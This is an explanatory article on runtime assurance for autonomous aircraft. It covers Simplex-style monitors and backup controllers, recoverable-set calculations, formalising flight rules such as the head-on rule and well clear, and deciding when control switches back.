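# Runtime assurance and rule-based safety gating for autonomous aircraft

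## The problem and the basic architecture

Runtime assurance is a way of keeping an aircraft safe while software that nobody has fully verified flies it. Engineers call this software the complex function, and it may be a neural network that steers a drone or a planner that picks routes. They surround it with a few functions simple enough to verify, which check its commands, or the effects of those commands, during the flight. When a check fails, these functions block the command, change it, or hand the aircraft to a simpler controller. The method also works when a person is flying. F-16 fighters have carried such a system, Auto GCAS, since 2014. It takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

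Many of the checks enforce ordinary rules, such as a height limit, a closed area or a minimum distance from people. A gate is any check that a proposed action or command must pass before it reaches the flight controls.

### Why verification before flight falls short

In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure is one that occurs once in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022). A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years of uninterrupted flight to log that many hours, so test flights alone can't show that a system meets this standard. Developers of conventional flight software provide other evidence by following the DO-178C standard, under which they start from written requirements, trace the code back to them and test against them.

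This procedure is hard to apply to very large programs, and for a trained neural network it fails at an early step. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the example of a network that has to recognise No Entry signs in pictures from a camera on a taxiing aircraft, so that the crew gets a warning. The requirement is easy to put in words, but no engineer can write down the rule that connects pixels to signs. Pai calls that rule g, the true function, and notes that it is usually unknown. Training on example pictures produces another function, f, and the developers hope that f agrees with g on pictures outside the training set. They can't test every possible picture, because even a grey one of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades has 256^4096 possible versions, a number almost ten thousand digits long. Most of those are meaningless noise, but nobody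 has a list of the ones that aren't. The gap between f and g on unseen inputs is called the generalisation error. According to Pai, nobody can calculate it exactly, but theory provides a bound that holds with some probability.

If a trained neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed and the code that runs it is deterministic, the network is a function from input to output, as *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) states explicitly. Chance does enter the training, since developers usually start from random weights and shuffle the examples, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks. But the aircraft carries the product of one run. It is therefore wrong to claim in general that learned software is non-deterministic, though people often use this claim to explain why it is hard to certify, arguing that a passed test proves little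 if the same input may give different outputs. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) called learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", and Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, still gives non-determinism as the reason why aviation's certification requirements break down for AI systems. Zietsman also quotes a better diagnosis from a European report on neural networks in aviation, which is that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". This problem concerns specification and exists even when a network's outputs never vary.

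There are exceptions. A network that keeps learning in flight changes its own weights, so earlier tests were run on a different function; *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) excludes such networks. Language models often draw each next word at random from a weighted list, so identical prompts can produce different texts. Timing can also vary even when the output does not. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that graphics processors shorten a network's average response time but make individual delays highly variable, which is a problem for a controller that must deliver commands on a strict schedule.

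For a fixed network, then, the randomness lies in the world that supplies the inputs. Pai's definition of the probability of failure shows this. In simplified notation:

P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all inputs x. P(x) is how often x occurs in operation, and e(x) is 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a given x, e(x) is the same on every flight. Moving the aircraft to an airport with more weathered signs changes P(x), and therefore the failure rate, even though the network's weights stay the same. Because the network always gives the same output for the same picture, repeating a test on that picture adds no information. Voting among three copies of the network fed the same picture doesn't protect against a wrong output either, because all three will produce it.

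Runtime assurance avoids having to know e(x) for every x. Engineers need to show only that the monitor recognises a dangerous situation from the aircraft's current state and that a safe alternative is available at that moment. Hobbs and colleagues observe that this proof does not get harder as the complex function grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when that function changes.

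### The parts, in the order in which data flow

Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, NASA's preliminary recommendations on the subject, place four trusted functions around the complex function.

**Input assurance** receives sensor readings and messages from other systems and delivers trusted inputs to the monitor and the backup function. Each input must also be the quantity that the receiving function needs. A valid barometric altitude does harm if the monitor uses it as height above the ground.

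The **complex function** receives the flight's goal and whatever data it needs, trusted or not. Its output, such as a route or a bank angle, is only a proposal.

The **monitor** determines whether a stated condition is violated or about to be. In many designs it receives both trusted inputs and the proposal, but in the industry standard ASTM F3269 it receives only trusted inputs. Brat and Pai list four things designers can have it observe: interactions at the system's boundary, the complex function's outputs, that function's inputs along with the assumptions about the environment, and its internal computation. Testing before flight helps designers choose among these. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that such testing identifies the regions in which a learned controller becomes unreliable.

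The **decision logic** receives the verdict and two candidate commands, one from the complex function and one from the backup. It passes one of the commands to the flight controls. Some gates, known as safety filters, compute a corrected command instead of choosing between two.

The **backup function** receives trusted inputs and produces its own commands. It can be far less capable than the function it replaces. For example, a drone that was inspecting a bridge may only hover. Brat and Pai ask engineers to verify that the backup works correctly and safely from any viable state in which the monitor might trigger it. They also ask that the monitor and the backup keep working if a fault disables the complex function.

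This demand for independence affects the hardware. Nesti and colleagues ran a neural controller under Linux in one isolated compartment of a chip. The monitor, backup controller, sensing and actuation were in a separate compartment reserved for safety-critical work, so the neural controller's commands could reach the motors only through trusted software. The same switch can handle commands that arrive too late as well as wrong ones. They tested this design on a pendulum and a small rover, not an aircraft, but the layout does not depend on the vehicle.

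Writers on the subject use the terms runtime monitoring, runtime verification and runtime assurance almost interchangeably, but Brat and Pai distinguish them. Runtime monitoring is observation of a running system, its functions or its surroundings. Runtime verification is monitoring in which a verification procedure checks the observed data, for instance against the requirement "whenever the battery falls below 30 per cent, the aircraft turns for home within five seconds". (Brat and Pai mostly treat these two terms as synonyms after distinguishing them.) Runtime assurance adds an action that the monitor triggers. Brat and Pai count a warning alarm as such an action, which is reasonable when a pilot is aboard. With nobody aboard, an alarm helps only if something responds to it, so for autonomous aircraft the term should be limited to monitoring combined with an action that itself keeps the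 aircraft safe.

### Origin in the Simplex architecture

The arrangement was first a way to upgrade control systems while they ran. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described the Simplex architecture as a way to replace faulty or outdated control software without stopping a factory. The standard protection at the time was to run identical copies on several computers and take the majority's output. This gave no defence against design errors and led to what they called the upgrade paradox. If only a minority of the computers were upgraded, the others would outvote them, but if the majority were upgraded, a single bug would bring the system down. Simplex allowed a new controller to run beside a trusted safety controller that met the same requirements but did not have to produce the same output, which they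 called analytic redundancy. They demonstrated this by balancing an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it, and inviting the audience to insert bugs into the control program as it ran. They reported that the control could get better but not worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the method to a chemical vapour deposition system of the kind used to make semiconductors. Sha described the idea in more general terms in a 2001 paper, which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem. By about 2014, Barron Associates was extending Simplex to unmanned aircraft for the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

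### One intervention, followed through

Suppose a small quadcopter is photographing a roof. A learned planner chooses its path, and the drone must stay inside a geofence, a boundary on the map. The backup function brakes at 4 metres per second squared and then hovers. (The figures are illustrative, and there is no wind.)

The drone is flying towards the fence at 10 metres per second. From that speed it needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to stop. The designers have added 4 metres for 0.4 seconds of delay, which covers the wait for the next check, the switch and the response of the motors. They have added another 2 metres for error in the satellite position. So at this speed the monitor checks ten times a second that at least 18.5 metres remain.

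At 30 metres from the fence, input assurance checks that the satellite position agrees with the inertial sensors, then passes on position and speed. The planner has chosen a camera angle on the far side of the fence and proposes continuing at full speed. The monitor checks that 30 is greater than 18.5, and the decision logic lets the command through, as it does the next eleven. At 18 metres the condition fails, and the decision logic switches from the planner to the backup function. The drone travels 3 more metres before braking starts and 12.5 while braking, stopping 2.5 metres short of the fence according to its position estimate. If that estimate was off by the full 2 metres, the drone stops half a metre short.

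Intervening only when the drone reached the fence would have been too late. Even 10 metres away, flying towards the fence at 10 metres per second, the drone would have broken no rule, but the backup function could no longer have stopped it from crossing. That state is in the safe set but outside the recoverable set. The safe set contains the states that violate no safety condition at that moment. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup function can keep the aircraft in the safe set from then on.

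The design must also specify when the planner gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched designs, which return control as soon as the monitor's condition holds again, from latched designs, which wait for a separate release condition. An unlatched design works badly here because the drone needs less room the slower it flies, so the condition holds again once it has slowed to about 1.25 metres per second. The planner would then repeatedly regain control, accelerate toward the fence and lose control, moving the drone closer to the boundary in short bursts. A latched design keeps the drone hovering until, for example, an operator has reviewed the situation.

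### Three places for a gate

The geofence check acts on a manoeuvre, which is a few seconds of flight. Designers can also put a gate earlier, on the mission plan, or later, on individual control commands.

A gate on the mission plan receives the tasks and waypoints before the aircraft carries them out. It may have seconds or minutes, enough to check the route against closed airspace, battery capacity and the flight's permissions. Hobbs and colleagues describe a nested design for an unmanned aircraft in which one layer checks that the task allocation is safe and another checks that the waypoints are safe. *GURU* (2026) takes a similar approach with a hierarchy of software agents. Learned agents form the high-performance tier, a validated tool such as a detect-and-avoid algorithm forms the verified tier, and a rules engine decides between them.

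A gate at the control-command level acts many times a second on the signals that move the control surfaces or motors. This gate keeps the aircraft stable and within its structural limits, because no other gate is fast enough. The division of labour between levels isn't strict, however. In the flight tests in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a gate of this kind on an F-16 blended the pilot's inputs with safe ones to limit g-forces, and also enforced altitude bounds and a geofence.

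Even a good gate on the commands does not remove the need for a gate on the plan. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a test in which a vehicle received randomly faulty mission commands, and safety checks at the vehicle level alone did not keep the mission correct. A small trial with a learned driving policy as the source of the commands suggested the same. These results come from road vehicles, but the reason for them applies to aircraft too, since a drone can fly to the wrong house without issuing a single command that fails a safety check. A gate on the plan has the opposite weakness, because it checks the plan before the flight and cannot respond to gusts along the way.

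The gates also depend on one another. Barron Associates wrote a contract for each level, stating what the level assumes and what it guarantees. For instance, the check on the aircraft's path assumes that the constraints on the faster control loops beneath it hold, and guarantees that the aircraft stays in safe regions of space. The firm's poster listed both the assumptions and the guarantees for mission planning as "TBD", and the firm asked in a note whether they would have to be specific to each mission.

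## Turning flight rules into conditions a computer can check

Pilots fly under the Rules of the Air, which run to some 15,000 words in the British version. A monitor can't apply these rules as written, because it can only compare measured quantities with numbers, and many of the rules rely on a pilot's judgement. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that changing "pilot" to "autonomous system" throughout the British text would leave it just as ambiguous. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications for a checking tool. That may hold for whole documents, but engineers have translated single rules by hand, and much of the work is choosing the numbers.

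### The head-on rule

If two aircraft approach each other "head-on, or approximately so", and there is danger of collision, each must turn right. In 2011 Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, put this into logic as

□(objectIsApproaching ⇒ direction = Right)

where □ means "at every moment from now on" and ⇒ means "implies". The logic is exact, but objectIsApproaching is only a yes-or-no message from a sensor unit. Whoever builds a real sensor unit still has to decide which encounters count as head-on and which of those are dangerous.

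A program can identify a head-on encounter by checking two angles. The other aircraft's heading must be nearly opposite to the drone's, say within 20 degrees, and the aircraft must appear nearly straight ahead, say within 15 degrees of the nose. These figures are illustrative, since the rule contains no angle. The limit on heading excludes a slower aircraft that the drone is overtaking, and the limit on bearing excludes traffic going the other way far off to one side.

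A different rule applies beyond the 20-degree cut-off. When two aircraft converge at an angle, one gives way and the other must keep its heading and speed, as Dubot explains in *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace*. A drone that would have to turn at 19 degrees may therefore have to fly straight on at 21. If the measured angle wavers around 20 degrees, the result will keep changing, so the designer should keep the first result until the encounter is over.

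For "danger of collision", a designer can borrow a definition that aviation engineers have already negotiated.

### Well clear

A pilot must see other aircraft and stay well clear of them, and judges by eye how far that is. An unmanned aircraft needs figures. RTCA, a US organisation that develops avionics standards, provides them in DO-365, its standard for detect-and-avoid systems. NASA publishes a reference implementation called DAIDALUS and explains the principle: two aircraft are well clear as long as certain distances and times, computed from their relative motion, stay outside set thresholds. In en-route flight they lose well clear when three conditions hold at once:

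- They are no more than 450 feet apart vertically.
- On their present courses they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- Modified tau, a measure of the time left, is between 0 and 35 seconds.

The formula for modified tau uses the horizontal distance r, the rate ṙ at which r changes (negative when the aircraft are closing) and a fixed distance D of 4,000 feet:

τmod = (D² − r²) / (r · ṙ)

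Dividing r by the closing speed can overstate the time left when aircraft are close together and converging slowly. At 4,100 feet and 10 feet per second, it gives 410 seconds, although a small turn by either aircraft could bring them together much sooner. Modified tau is only 20 seconds in that case, and by convention it is zero once r falls below 4,000 feet.

Suppose a drone is flying north at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots. Another aircraft is flying south at the same speed, 20,000 feet ahead, 3,000 feet to the right and 300 feet higher. The horizontal distance is 20,224 feet and is shrinking by 395.6 feet per second, so

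τmod = (4,000² − 20,224²) / (20,224 × −395.6) ≈ 49 seconds

The vertical distance and the predicted miss distance are already below their limits, but modified tau is not, so the aircraft are still well clear. Fourteen seconds later, modified tau drops below 35 seconds and they are no longer well clear, although they are more than two nautical miles apart. If the vertical distance had been 500 feet, they would have stayed well clear even if one had flown directly over the other.

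A monitor has to act before that point. Under the alerting scheme for the first edition of DO-365, the remote pilot receives a corrective alert about 55 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear and a "Traffic, Maneuver Now" warning about 25 seconds before. In this encounter, the warning would have come when the other aircraft was about 24,500 feet ahead.

The en-route thresholds date from that first edition. DO-365C Change 1 followed in March 2025, and in February 2026 the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2026), signed an equipment standard tied to it, TSO-C211a. In June the FAA (2026) still listed a successor, DO-365D, as in progress. ASTM (2025) has a separate standard for smaller unmanned aircraft, which sets safety performance thresholds but does not prescribe the system's architecture.

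The right thresholds also depend on what the drone can detect. Some aircraft carry no transponder to report their position, so the drone must find them with its own radar, and a small radar has a short range. NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019) compares four smaller definitions of "well clear" for these "non-cooperative" aircraft. One of the two primary candidates was a cylinder with a radius of 2,200 feet, extending 450 feet above and below the drone, with no time term. If an aircraft entered it and neither aircraft manoeuvred, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 5 per cent. The encounter above would not violate this definition, because the aircraft pass 3,000 feet apart. A draft of the FAA's *TSO-C212a* (2025), the equipment standard for the radar, also refers to one definition for en-route flight and another for non-cooperative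 intruders.

### What counts as a turn

"Danger of collision" can now mean that the drone will lose well clear within 25 seconds if it stays on its present course. The example then meets every condition of the head-on rule, because the headings are opposite and the other aircraft is 8.5 degrees to the right of the nose, so the drone must turn right, across the other aircraft's path.

If both aircraft immediately turn 30 degrees to the right, they pass about 7,400 feet apart. If only the drone turns right, they pass about 2,300 feet apart, which is closer than the 3,000 feet if neither turns. If the drone alone turns left, they pass about 8,100 feet apart. The head-on rule depends on both aircraft following it, and a formula that checks only one aircraft's direction doesn't account for that.

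The formula also leaves out the speed of the turn. At 3 degrees per second, a 30-degree turn takes 10 seconds. The simulated aircraft in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) turned at 0.83 degrees per second and would have needed 36 seconds. A usable definition therefore needs both an angle and a deadline, such as 30 degrees to the right within 15 seconds.

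### Airspace boundaries

Closed airspace is easier to turn into conditions because the authorities already describe it in numbers. In an example from the 2014 study, a warning about a smoke cloud gives the position of its centre, a radius of 5 nautical miles and a height of 10,000 feet. An aircraft is outside if it is more than 5 nautical miles from the centre or above 10,000 feet. For a polygonal area, the computer can extend a line from the aircraft's position in any direction and count how many times it crosses the boundary. The aircraft is inside if the count is odd.

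The monitor must again leave the aircraft room to manoeuvre. A fixed-wing aircraft can't brake and hover as the quadcopter can at the geofence, so it has to turn. At 120 knots and a turn rate of 3 degrees per second, its turning radius is 0.64 nautical miles. If it is heading for the centre of the smoke cloud, it must begin its turn about 5.6 nautical miles from the centre, and earlier still to allow for delay and position error.

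### Temporal logic and generated monitors

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how things change over time. Besides □ it has ◇, which means "at some moment, now or later". In the basic version, linear temporal logic, time advances in steps. Metric and signal temporal logic add clock times, which suits moving vehicles better. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a minimum distance from an obstacle:

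□[0,∞) dist(vehicle, obstacle) ≥ d_min

In words: at all times in the future, the distance between the vehicle and the obstacle is at least d_min. With the definitions chosen above, the head-on rule becomes

□((headOn ∧ danger) ⇒ ◇[0,15] turnedRight)

In words, this means that from now on, whenever another aircraft is approaching head-on and there is danger of collision, the drone will have turned right within 15 seconds.

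To detect violations in flight, the monitor needs the formula's 15-second deadline. If the drone only had to turn eventually, the monitor could never report a violation, because the drone might still turn later. With the deadline, the monitor needs little more than a timer that starts when both conditions become true and stops when the drone has turned. As written, the formula requires the drone to turn even if the other aircraft turns away after two seconds, so an engineer would add "or the danger has passed". Because a 15-second timer runs out only when the turn is already overdue, a monitor meant to prevent a collision needs a shorter deadline that leaves the backup function time to turn the drone.

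Engineers can generate such monitors instead of programming them by hand. In NASA's Copilot, they write conditions on streams of data, such as successive altitude readings, and a compiler translates these into C code that needs a fixed amount of memory. RTLola, a similar language that researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have used on unmanned aircraft, can also express sums and averages over the last few seconds. Its tools calculate how much memory a monitor needs before the flight, so the monitor can't run out of memory in the air. For well clear, NASA has also specified the core algorithms of DAIDALUS in PVS, a system for machine-checked proofs. None of these tools can check whether a number chosen for a rule, such as 15 seconds, is the right one.

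### Checking the decisions before flight

The same kind of formula is also useful before take-off. A model checker is a program that explores every possible execution of a model and looks for one that violates a formula. In 2011 Webster and colleagues applied one to the Executive, a program that makes an unmanned aircraft's high-level decisions. In their model, the sensor unit and navigation software could send messages at any time, and air traffic control could grant or refuse permission to taxi.

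One study used a model checker to test whether an autonomous aircraft's decision-making software, called the Executive, obeyed three rules: turn right when meeting an aircraft head-on, make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and do not taxi without permission. An aircraft that meets another head-on near an aerodrome can't obey both turning rules, so the first formula for left turns excluded cases where an object was approaching. The Executive satisfied all three rules. Checking a simple version of it took milliseconds, and checking a richer one with 44 plans took minutes to hours. The model checker also found an error deliberately planted in the richer version. Avoidance no longer took priority over navigation, so the aircraft started a right turn and then turned left.

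The 2014 study extended the list to 23 properties, some from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about good piloting. The properties mostly concern statements stored in the Executive's memory, which the researchers metaphorically call its beliefs. Three duties became the same formula: turning right in a head-on encounter, avoiding collisions even when air traffic control has given clearance, and not flying dangerously close to others. The formula requires that if the Executive believes an intruder is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has entered its emergency-avoidance phase. The formula doesn't include the right turn, which Webster and colleagues assumed the route planner would supply. They also assumed that the sensors were accurate and that the flight controls would carry out the plan. If a sensor missed the intruder, the aircraft could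 collide without violating the formula.

One property did involve a physical distance. British rules forbid flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, and the researchers also applied this limit to other aircraft. To check it, they added positions and speeds to the model, with a single intruder flying straight at the aircraft at the same height. They varied the range at which the sensor detected the intruder from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the rule held every time.

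They also compared the model with a flight simulator. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the closest distance was 1,129 feet in the model but only 820 feet in the simulator. They suspected that the difference was partly because the modelled aircraft changed heading instantly. When they gave it the simulator's turn rate, the model's closest distance fell to 929 feet, and the rule still held for all the sensor ranges. The remaining error of 109 feet doesn't affect the result when the limit is 500 feet, but if the limit were 900 feet, the model checker would have approved an aircraft that broke the rule in the simulator.

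The most persuasive result was an error in how the Executive handled fuel readings. It failed to delete an old reading, so it could hold two and approve a route based on the wrong one. Simulated flights had not exposed the error because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. The model checker found a violation in under six minutes, but took almost two hours to confirm the repair because it had to check every state to show that no violation remained.

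### Graded thresholds

With a sharp threshold, an aircraft 3,999 feet away counts as too close and one 4,001 feet away does not. Fuzzy logic lets categories apply by degree, so an obstacle can be mostly "near" and partly "medium". *Optimal Take-off under Fuzzy Clearances* (Henry, Tsai and Cohen, 2026) tries this for a drone that has to avoid aircraft and birds as it takes off.

The system first sets a radius to keep clear around each obstacle. For an aircraft, this is always 5,556 metres, or 3 nautical miles. For birds, it is 2.5 times the size of the flock plus 100, 200 or 300 metres, which comes to about 990 metres for the largest flock considered. Twelve rules then turn distance and closing rate into a degree of urgency, and nine more combine urgency with the radius to decide whether the drone should recalculate its path. The last step is meant to save computing time when nothing important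 has changed.

The 3-nautical-mile threshold comes from air traffic control separation rules. It is more than four times the 4,000 feet in the definition of well clear. Both figures have a respectable source in aviation, so tracing a threshold to a regulation is not enough to show that it suits the task.

Each run of the path optimiser took 2 to 3 seconds with a very simple aircraft model. But the penalty for entering an obstacle's zone stayed at zero in every simulation, so obstacles had no effect on the path, even when they moved. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the system can avoid obstacles. Henry and colleagues blame an incompatibility between the latest versions of two software packages, but they had not yet tried older versions, so a mistake in their own set-up remains possible. They also found that the output that triggers recalculation did not rise steadily with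 its inputs, and they plan to tune it.

Even a repaired version would not be a gate, because the optimiser can still plan a path through a zone if the path incurs a penalty. Henry and colleagues chose this deliberately, because an updated zone might suddenly reach the drone's position, and a strict prohibition might then leave the optimiser unable to find a path.

### Rules that resist translation

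US rules require pilots to maintain "vigilance" to see and avoid other aircraft. The rule's purpose, freedom from collision, is easy to formalise, as Sogokon and colleagues argue, but a pilot can avoid collisions without being vigilant. Webster and colleagues tried to formalise attention itself. They expressed the duty to pay attention to air traffic control as □◇ polled(atc), which means that the Executive will always eventually poll the radio subsystem again. Polling once an hour would satisfy this condition. Adding a one-second deadline would make it a useful check that the software is still running, but not that it recognises an aircraft when one appears.

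Over a congested area of a city, town or settlement, an aircraft must stay 1,000 feet above the highest fixed obstacle within 600 metres. The rule gives numbers for height and distance but not for congestion. The 2014 study represents the whole condition as an alert from the detect-and-avoid sensor, without specifying how a sensor would measure congestion. A practical solution is to mark congested areas on a map before the flight, so that the computer only has to check a boundary and a height limit. This relies on a person's judgement made in advance, so the map will be wrong if a festival is held in a field marked as uncongested. According to Dubot, the height is meant to let the aircraft land in an emergency without hurting people on the ground. To check that directly, the monitor would need data on how far the aircraft can glide and where the people are.

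The hardest provision to translate is the pilot's right to depart from the rules in the interest of safety. Webster and colleagues formalised one such case in 2011. If the approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a drone that turned right would move into its path. They gave the Executive extra plans and split the head-on formula into three: turn left if the other aircraft intends to turn left, turn right if it intends to turn right, and turn right if its intention is unknown. The Executive satisfied all three, but the sensor unit supplied the other aircraft's intention as a finished message, and the model did not cover how to infer that intention from the movement of a wing.

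This approach covers only the exceptions that somebody has foreseen. A general clause such as "unless it is safer to break the rule" would require the monitor to compare the consequences of every available action, which would make the monitor too complex to verify. Not all legislators want such a clause, either. Fisher and colleagues note that German law, when they were writing, did not allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even to save a life. Designers can also rank the rules in advance, so that avoiding a collision comes before turning right. NASA ranks its monitors by the consequence of ignoring each one.

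## Switching to a backup controller in time

The quadcopter at the geofence could obey every rule and still be in a state from which the backup function can't save it. To prevent this, a monitor has to predict whether the backup function could still save the aircraft and hand over control before recovery becomes impossible.

### Safe and recoverable states

Let x be the state of the aircraft, meaning the quantities that determine how it will move, such as height and sink rate. A safety condition is a function φ of the state that is positive or zero while the aircraft meets the condition. If two aircraft in formation must stay 30 metres apart, φ(x) is their distance minus 30. The safe set S contains the states that meet every condition:

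S = {x : φ(x) ≥ 0 for every condition φ}

The recoverable set R also depends on the backup function. Let b(t, x) be the state that the aircraft reaches if it starts at x and the backup flies it for t seconds. Then

R = {x : b(t, x) is in S for every t ≥ 0}

An aircraft in R therefore stays in R as long as the backup is flying it, which engineers call forward invariance. Hobbs and colleagues call S the "constraint set" and R the "safe set".

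Suppose an aircraft is sinking at v metres per second, and the backup function pulls up with an upward acceleration a and then holds level flight. S contains every height above the ground. The aircraft drops v²/(2a) metres before it stops sinking, so R contains only heights of at least v²/(2a). If v is 100 metres per second and a is 40 metres per second squared, that minimum is 125 metres. An aircraft sinking at that speed at a height of 90 metres is still in S but outside R, so the backup can no longer keep it from hitting the ground.

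A gentler backup that pulls up at 20 metres per second squared needs 250 metres, so its recoverable set is smaller and the complex function has less room to operate. The viability kernel is the largest recoverable set that any backup could achieve.

### The switching rule

A monitor that checked only S would trigger only when the aircraft reached the ground. Raising the limit to a fixed 100 metres doesn't solve the problem, because the limit has to depend on the sink rate. If the aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second and the backup takes half a second to respond, the aircraft has fallen to 50 metres by the time it starts to pull up, and it hits the ground at 77 metres per second. In a gentle descent of 20 metres per second, the same aircraft needs only 15 metres to pull up, so the 100-metre limit would trigger far too early and make landing impossible.

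The monitor should hand over to the backup if one more decision cycle under the complex function could take the aircraft out of R. Checking only whether the aircraft is in R now isn't enough, because it may have left by the next check. In Hobbs and colleagues' version, the monitor predicts the state that the proposed command would produce one cycle later. If that state is in R, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over. An aircraft that starts in R then stays there, because in each cycle it follows either a command that passed this check or the backup, which keeps it in R by definition.

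For the descent, the rule becomes a minimum height:

height needed = v · t + v²/(2a) + buffer

Here t is the total delay, from the start of the wait for the next check until the aircraft responds. With a sink rate of 100 metres per second, a delay of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 50 metres before the pull-up begins and 125 metres during it. It therefore needs 175 metres, plus the buffer for errors in the measured height and the terrain map. Each further second of delay adds 100 metres. Halving the sink rate reduces the height needed before the buffer to 56 metres, about a third as much, because the pull-up distance grows with the square of the speed.

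With a buffer of 30 metres, the threshold is 205 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, it might accept a command at 210 metres and reject one at 200. The aircraft then loses 40 metres of height during the remaining delay of 0.4 seconds and 125 metres during the pull-up, so it levels off 35 metres above the ground, about three seconds after the switch.

The word "could" in the rule matters when the monitor does not receive the proposed command, as in the architecture of ASTM F3269. The monitor's calculation must then use the worst command that the complex function might give. If the complex function can increase the sink rate by 10 metres per second every second, the aircraft may be sinking at 105 metres per second when the pull-up begins. The height needed, before adding the buffer, rises from 175 to 189 metres.

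In the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, two of the example conditions for activating the backup have the inequality reversed. Code that follows them literally would engage the backup well inside R and leave the complex function in control at the edge.

### Finding the recoverable set

In the descent example, one line of algebra gives R. For a real aircraft, R also depends on airspeed, bank angle, weight, direction of flight and uneven terrain. Engineers can either compute R before the flight and store it, or have the aircraft simulate the backup manoeuvre in flight.

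To compute R in advance, designers often look for an energy-like quantity V that falls whenever the backup is in control. Because V falls, the backup can't carry the aircraft out of the region where V is below some value c. If every state in that region is safe, the whole region belongs to R. During flight, the monitor only has to calculate V and compare it with c. Nesti and colleagues used this method for their pendulum, with the largest ellipsoid they could fit inside the region from which the backup recovers.

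The stored region is usually smaller than R. In one example from Hobbs and colleagues, the position and velocity of a weight on a spring must both stay between −1 and 1. The region they find is an ellipse that covers about 69 per cent of the square of allowed states. The backup could also recover from some states outside the ellipse, so in those states the system switches from the complex function to the backup unnecessarily.

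Computing a larger region takes more work, and the work grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each of six variables into 50 intervals produces more than 15 billion cells. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, needed about 100 minutes on a laptop to certify one backup controller for a ground robot whose state had just two variables, its sideways distance from a path and its heading error. Looking up the result was cheap. The decision software took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control cycle of 50 milliseconds. (The worst case is a measurement over some 82,000 cycles, not a proven upper limit.)

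A monitor that simulates the backup needs no map of R. In every cycle, it predicts the next state under the proposed command, then simulates the backup from there for a fixed time. It accepts the command if the simulated flight stays in S throughout and ends in a state that engineers know to be safe indefinitely. This state may be a hover for a drone or a circle in clear airspace for a fixed-wing aircraft. Without the check on the end state, a monitor that simulates ten seconds of flight would accept a command even if the aircraft would hit a hill in the eleventh second. The F-16's Auto GCAS is one system that simulates its recovery.

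Simulation adapts more easily to change than a stored region does. If ice on the wings reduces the available acceleration from 40 to 30 metres per second squared, the height needed in the descent example rises from 175 to 217 metres. A monitor that simulates the pull-up needs only the new acceleration, whereas a stored region has to be recomputed. Both monitors will be wrong if nothing on board detects the ice.

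A simulation takes computing time, and its error grows as it predicts further ahead. It also calculates only separate points. At 100 metres per second and ten points a second, the points are 10 metres apart, so the simulation could miss a mast between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider separate points good enough for most practical purposes, and suggest smaller steps or a proven margin around the obstacles where they aren't. To allow for gusts, the monitor would have to simulate a whole set of possible flights. Programs usually enclose such a set in a simple shape at each step, which includes states that the aircraft can't reach. This excess accumulates over the steps, so the monitor intervenes too early.

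The two methods work well together because the larger the safe region computed in advance, the sooner the simulation reaches it.

Simulation also changes what engineers have to verify. Brat and Pai want engineers to verify the backup function for every state in which it might take over. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the backup can be a neural network. The network generates an escape path, a separate program checks it, and the aircraft stores the last path that passed. If the network fails to find a new path, the aircraft flies the stored one. Engineers then have to verify the checking program and the controller that must follow the path accurately, instead of the network.

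### Giving control back

After the descent, the aircraft is flying level at 35 metres. With a sink rate of zero, it needs only the 30-metre buffer, so an unlatched design would return control to the complex function at once and soon take it away again, as with the quadcopter at the geofence. If the complex function accelerated the aircraft downward at 10 metres per second squared, the backup would take over again after about 0.6 seconds. The repeated switching also wears out the actuators.

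The usual remedy is hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning control to the complex function stricter than the condition for taking it away. For example, designers might require the aircraft to have climbed to 300 metres and stopped sinking before returning control. If the complex function then dives again, the backup will still take over, but such switches will happen much less often. Designers could also limit how many times the complex function can regain control in one flight.

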